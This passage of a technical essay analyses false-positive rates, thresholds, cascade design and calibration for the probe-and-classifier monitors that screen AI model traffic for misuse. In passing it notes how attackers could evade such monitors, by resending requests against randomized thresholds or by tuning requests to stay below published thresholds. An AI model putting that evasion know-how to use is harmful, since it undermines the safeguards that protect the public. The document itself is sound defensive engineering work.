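The 0.050% is a share of queries in a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 between December 1, 2025 and January 1, 2026. In a shadow deployment, a monitor normally scores live traffic without acting on it. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. This is probably a share of exchanges, though the paper doesn't define the unit.

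The paper defines the 0.05% as the share of all production queries that the system refused, including any real attacks, although Anthropic's blog post about the same system, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, calls it a refusal rate "on harmless queries". If attacks are rare, the FPR is at most about 0.05%, and lower if some of the refusals were correct.

The post also reports that refusals fell 87% from the original system's rate of 0.38%. The drop is about a third when measured from the 0.073% that Anthropic found for its own version of the earlier design. The new system refuses slightly more than the cascade it replaced, and its main advantage over that cascade is that it uses one-eighth of the compute. Red-teamers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, but they would be expected to find only 1.7 at the older cascade's rate, so the result is little evidence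 of better protection.

### How developers weigh false alarms against misses

Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds by weighting the FPR on ordinary prompts at 50 and the miss rate at 5. With these weights, raising the FPR by one percentage point is worthwhile only if the miss rate falls by more than ten points.

These weights may look as if Google cares more about false alarms than about attacks. But they apply to rates, and harmless prompts vastly outnumber attacks. If a share $\pi$ of prompts is harmful, the weights imply that one missed attack costs as much as

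$$\frac{5}{50}\cdot\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

false alarms. With one harmful prompt in 100,000, that is about 10,000 false alarms, and with one in 1,000 it is about 100. The weights therefore make sense only together with an estimate of how common attacks are. Google doesn't say what weights or thresholds its deployed probes use.

In 2026, Anthropic has written more about where it sets its thresholds. According to *Section 3*, a summary of the cyber chapter in the Claude Mythos Preview system card, probes monitor three categories of cyber use. Fortune's *Anthropic's newest model excels at finding security vulnerabilities, but raises cybersecurity risks* describes probes that flag possible misuse of Claude Opus 4.6 in real time. Anthropic's posts on the later Claude Fable 5 refer more generally to classifiers and don't specify whether they read activations, but choosing a threshold is the same problem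 either way.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company blocks some requests it considers likely to be benign, as a safety margin. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A false alarm on Fable 5 inconveniences the user less than a refusal would, because a less capable model answers instead.

A safety margin makes the term "false positive" ambiguous. In a post on Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic counts any benign prompt that the classifier blocks as a false positive, including prompts inside the margin. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 counts only blocked uses that "the classifier is not intended to block". By this second definition, Fable 5.1 has fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, although its safeguards are more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5. A monitor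 could have a low false positive rate by the second definition and still block a large share of a security engineer's ordinary work.

### One user over many exchanges

Even a refusal rate of 0.05% per exchange can matter, because people use these models repeatedly. If the refusals are independent false alarms, the chance of at least one grows with the number of exchanges, just as it grows with the number of tokens and concepts the monitor checks.

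| Exchanges | Chance of at least one false refusal |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% |
| 100 | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 39% |
| 7,300 (20 a day for a year) | 97% |

To keep the chance below 1% over 1,000 exchanges, the operator would need a rate of about 0.001% per exchange.

In practice, false alarms fall mostly on certain users. Suppose that 1% of users are biologists with a false refusal rate of 4% per exchange, while everyone else has a rate of 0.01%. The average is still 0.05%. If 1,000 users each have 100 exchanges, the monitor produces about 50 false refusals, and 40 of them go to the ten biologists. Only about 2% of users see a false refusal, fewer than the 4.9% in the table, but nearly every biologist does, usually several times. The probe's higher flag rate on benign scientific requests suggests that Anthropic's false alarms may be uneven in this way.

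Exchanges within a conversation are also dependent. A user who resends a refused question will probably get another refusal. If the monitor keeps the highest score from earlier turns, one spike on harmless text can block the rest of the conversation.

Repetition also helps attackers. Kramár and colleagues point out that if a cascade chose randomly between two policies, an attacker could resend a request until it got through, so they see an advantage in fixed thresholds.

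### What a cascade changes

In a simple cascade, the second stage examines only what the first stage escalates, and the system refuses only if both object. Let $a$ be the share of benign exchanges that the first stage escalates, and $q$ the share of those that the second stage then refuses. The final FPR is

$$R_0 = a\,q$$

The first-stage threshold therefore mainly determines how much compute the system uses. In Anthropic's older cascade, the first stage processed all traffic and used about a third as much compute per check as the second, which processed about 10% of traffic. If one second-stage check counts as 1 unit of compute, the older cascade used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units per exchange. A probe uses almost no compute, so the new system's total is close to its escalation rate of 0.055. The older cascade thus used about eight times as much, which matches the reported eightfold saving.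 Anthropic's 2025 study found that using a moving-average probe as the first stage could cut compute more than tenfold without significantly reducing performance.

The final FPR depends on whether the two stages err on the same inputs. In production, the first stage escalated 5.5% of exchanges, and 0.05% of exchanges ended in a refusal, which is about one in 110 of those escalated. If a second stage with an FPR of 0.1% erred independently of the first, the figure would be one in 1,000. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because some refusals were probably correct and Anthropic hasn't published the final threshold. The stages probably still share some errors, since a harmless question about toxins can look suspicious to both.

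Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. They measured this on jailbreak attempts, so the result helps explain why the combination catches more attacks. It doesn't show how often both stages wrongly flag the same benign exchange.

The rates in this example are invented. The first stage escalates 5% of benign short exchanges, which have 1,000 tokens. Long exchanges have 100,000 tokens and ten times the effective number of looks, so the first stage escalates 40% of the benign ones. The second stage's own FPR doubles from 0.1% on short exchanges to 0.2% on long ones. This doubling is plausible because Gemini 2.5 Flash's FPR as a classifier also roughly doubled on long prompts.

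| | Short exchanges | Long exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| First stage escalates | 5% | 40% |
| Second stage would refuse if it saw everything | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Share of those errors that the first stage escalates | 50% | 90% |
| Final FPR per exchange | 0.05% | 0.18% |
| Final FPR if the stages erred independently | 0.005% | 0.08% |

The first stage's false positive rate is eight times as high on long exchanges as on short ones, but the final rate is only 3.6 times as high. The final rate can't exceed 0.2%, the second stage's own false positive rate, even if the probe escalates everything.

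Compute use has no such protection. If 5% of exchanges are long, the second stage processes about 2,050 tokens per exchange on average, and nearly 98% of those tokens come from long exchanges. If the first stage's rate had stayed at 5% for long exchanges, the average would be about 300 tokens. The overall FPR rises only from 0.05% to 0.057%, so an operator who tracked only that number would hardly notice the problem.

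Neither company's published design is quite this simple. Anthropic computes the final score for an escalated exchange as

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Each extra point from the probe cancels 1.2 points from the classifier, so a high enough probe score can override the classifier. If the final threshold were 0, for example, a probe score of 6 would lead to a refusal even when the classifier scored the exchange at −7. If long inputs raise the probe's highest score, they also raise the final score, and the second stage's own FPR no longer limits the overall FPR.

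Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds on the probe. Prompts below the lower one pass, prompts above the upper one raise an alarm, and a language model judges only those in between. A cascade that deferred about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower test error than either the probe or Flash alone. They also report that a cascade can beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost, though the error bars are wide. Because an extreme score on a harmless prompt raises an alarm without the language model checking it, the upper threshold needs the same correction for length as the threshold of a probe used alone. The operator could instead remove the upper threshold and send every prompt above the lower one to the language model, at a higher cost.

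### Rates that developers haven't published

Neither Cunningham and colleagues nor Kramár and colleagues break down production false alarms by input length. Anthropic's overall refusal rate of 0.05% could be the same whether length had no effect or every refusal came from the longest 1% of exchanges, which would then have a refusal rate of 5%.

The two papers don't report a production FPR per conversation, per user or per agent task, and they don't report how many refused queries reviewers judged harmless. These numbers would also help outsiders judge the monitors. Anthropic gives one escalation rate for all traffic, while Google gives none for its deployed probes. Google's paper covers only input monitoring, so it has no evidence about false alarms while a model is writing.

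Developers have some reason not to publish exact thresholds, because they could help an attacker tune a request to stay just below them. A table of false positive rates by length would reveal much less, although it could show attackers where the monitor is more lenient.

### Setting and maintaining a threshold

An operator should first decide what counts as one false alarm. For a chat service that refuses single answers, it is natural to count false alarms per exchange and set a separate limit on them over a typical user's month. For an agent that halts at the first alarm, the operator should count them per task. The operator also has to decide whether requests inside a safety margin count as benign. If they do, the threshold has to rise until most of them pass, which would undo the margin.

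The next step is to calibrate the complete monitor, with every concept, both stages and the same smoothing as in operation. A refusal rate measured on one stage may not match that of the whole system in operation. In Anthropic's older cascade, the second stage had a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, but the whole system refused 0.036% of production queries. Anthropic's probe also smooths its scores differently in training and in operation, so a threshold set on training scores might not suit the deployed ones. Cunningham and colleagues found that software bugs could create effective jailbreaks, and they recommend testing the whole system end to end. A bug that changes scores could also cause false alarms.

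Benign data can come from a shadow deployment, which records the highest score of each real exchange without refusing anyone. In a cascade, the operator would also record the final decision and score. Live traffic may contain attacks, so reviewers should check the highest-scoring exchanges before the operator sets the threshold. If reviewers find that 90% of the exchanges above a threshold are harmless and the threshold flags 0.05% of traffic, the FPR is about 0.045%.

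For an FPR of 0.05% with 95% confidence, the order-statistic rule needs at least 5,990 benign units in each length bin. Measuring the rate with a standard error of about 10% of its value takes far more data, roughly 100 false alarms, or 200,000 exchanges at that rate. A large service can quickly collect enough short exchanges, but a small one may have to accept a looser FPR limit for its longest inputs or send every alarm on those inputs to a reviewer.

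The operator should report the FPR for each length bin, along with the number of benign units and false alarms in that bin. The average FPR can stay level while the FPR on long inputs rises sharply, as the cascade example showed. The counts matter because zero false alarms among 200 long benign inputs is still compatible with an FPR of about 1.5%.

Each new concept needs a share of the false-alarm budget. Suppose an operator runs a weapons monitor with an FPR of 0.05% and adds a cyber monitor with the same rate. Together they could falsely refuse up to 0.1% of exchanges, which would mean a 9.5% chance of at least one false refusal in 100 independent exchanges. Keeping the total at 0.05% with equal shares leaves 0.025% for each monitor and doubles the minimum sample to about 12,000.

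Finally, the operator has to recalibrate whenever something changes the scores or the inputs:

- A new model has new activations, so the developer usually has to retrain the probe, and the old threshold no longer means anything.
- A higher context limit admits inputs longer than any in the calibration set.
- A new product or group of users changes the mix of topics and lengths.
- A retrained classifier may make different mistakes. After researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. It also flagged benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

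The old threshold can stay in use while the new monitor runs in shadow mode, if the model and its inputs haven't changed. A new model needs its own shadow period before launch, or a cautious threshold until enough data arrive.

### Can better training replace these corrections?

A developer might object that a better monitor could use one threshold for text of every length, because harmless text would never score high, however long it was.

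Training can remove many false alarms. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) reported that the company had rewritten the rules defining harmful and harmless biology requests and retrained its classifier on new data. In its tests, Fable 5 handed over about 85% fewer biology requests to a less capable model. Part of that drop comes from a policy decision to allow more requests, so it doesn't measure accuracy alone. Even a true 85% cut in the false positive rate would offset only a roughly sevenfold increase in the effective number of looks, and contexts can vary in length by a factor of a thousand.

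Training on long inputs largely stopped the Gemini attention probe from missing long attacks. But the retrained probe's FPR remained far above 0.05% on both short and long prompts, so an operator who wanted to refuse requests based on the probe alone would still have to choose a new threshold.

Long-context training also increased the training cost 22-fold. Kramár and colleagues normally load all the training activations into memory and go through them 1,000 times. The long prompts made that impossible, so they had to build a system that fed the activations in batches and balanced long and short examples. The extra cost may be affordable for one small probe, but it is harder to justify for 100 training runs per design, or for an automated search like theirs, which tried about 2,500 designs. Their rolling attention probe showed that a better design can sometimes replace the long-context data.

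Calibration also needs long inputs, but the monitor has to process each one only once. Even so, 5,990 prompts of 900,000 tokens each add up to 5.4 billion tokens. In a shadow deployment, the model is already processing its users' long prompts, so running the probe on them adds almost no computation.

Better training separates harmful from harmless scores, which lets a monitor catch more attacks at a given FPR, but the operator still needs calibration to find the threshold that produces that FPR. A developer with a limited budget could therefore calibrate by length first, measure how many long attacks the monitor misses at the resulting thresholds, and pay for long-context training only if it misses too many.
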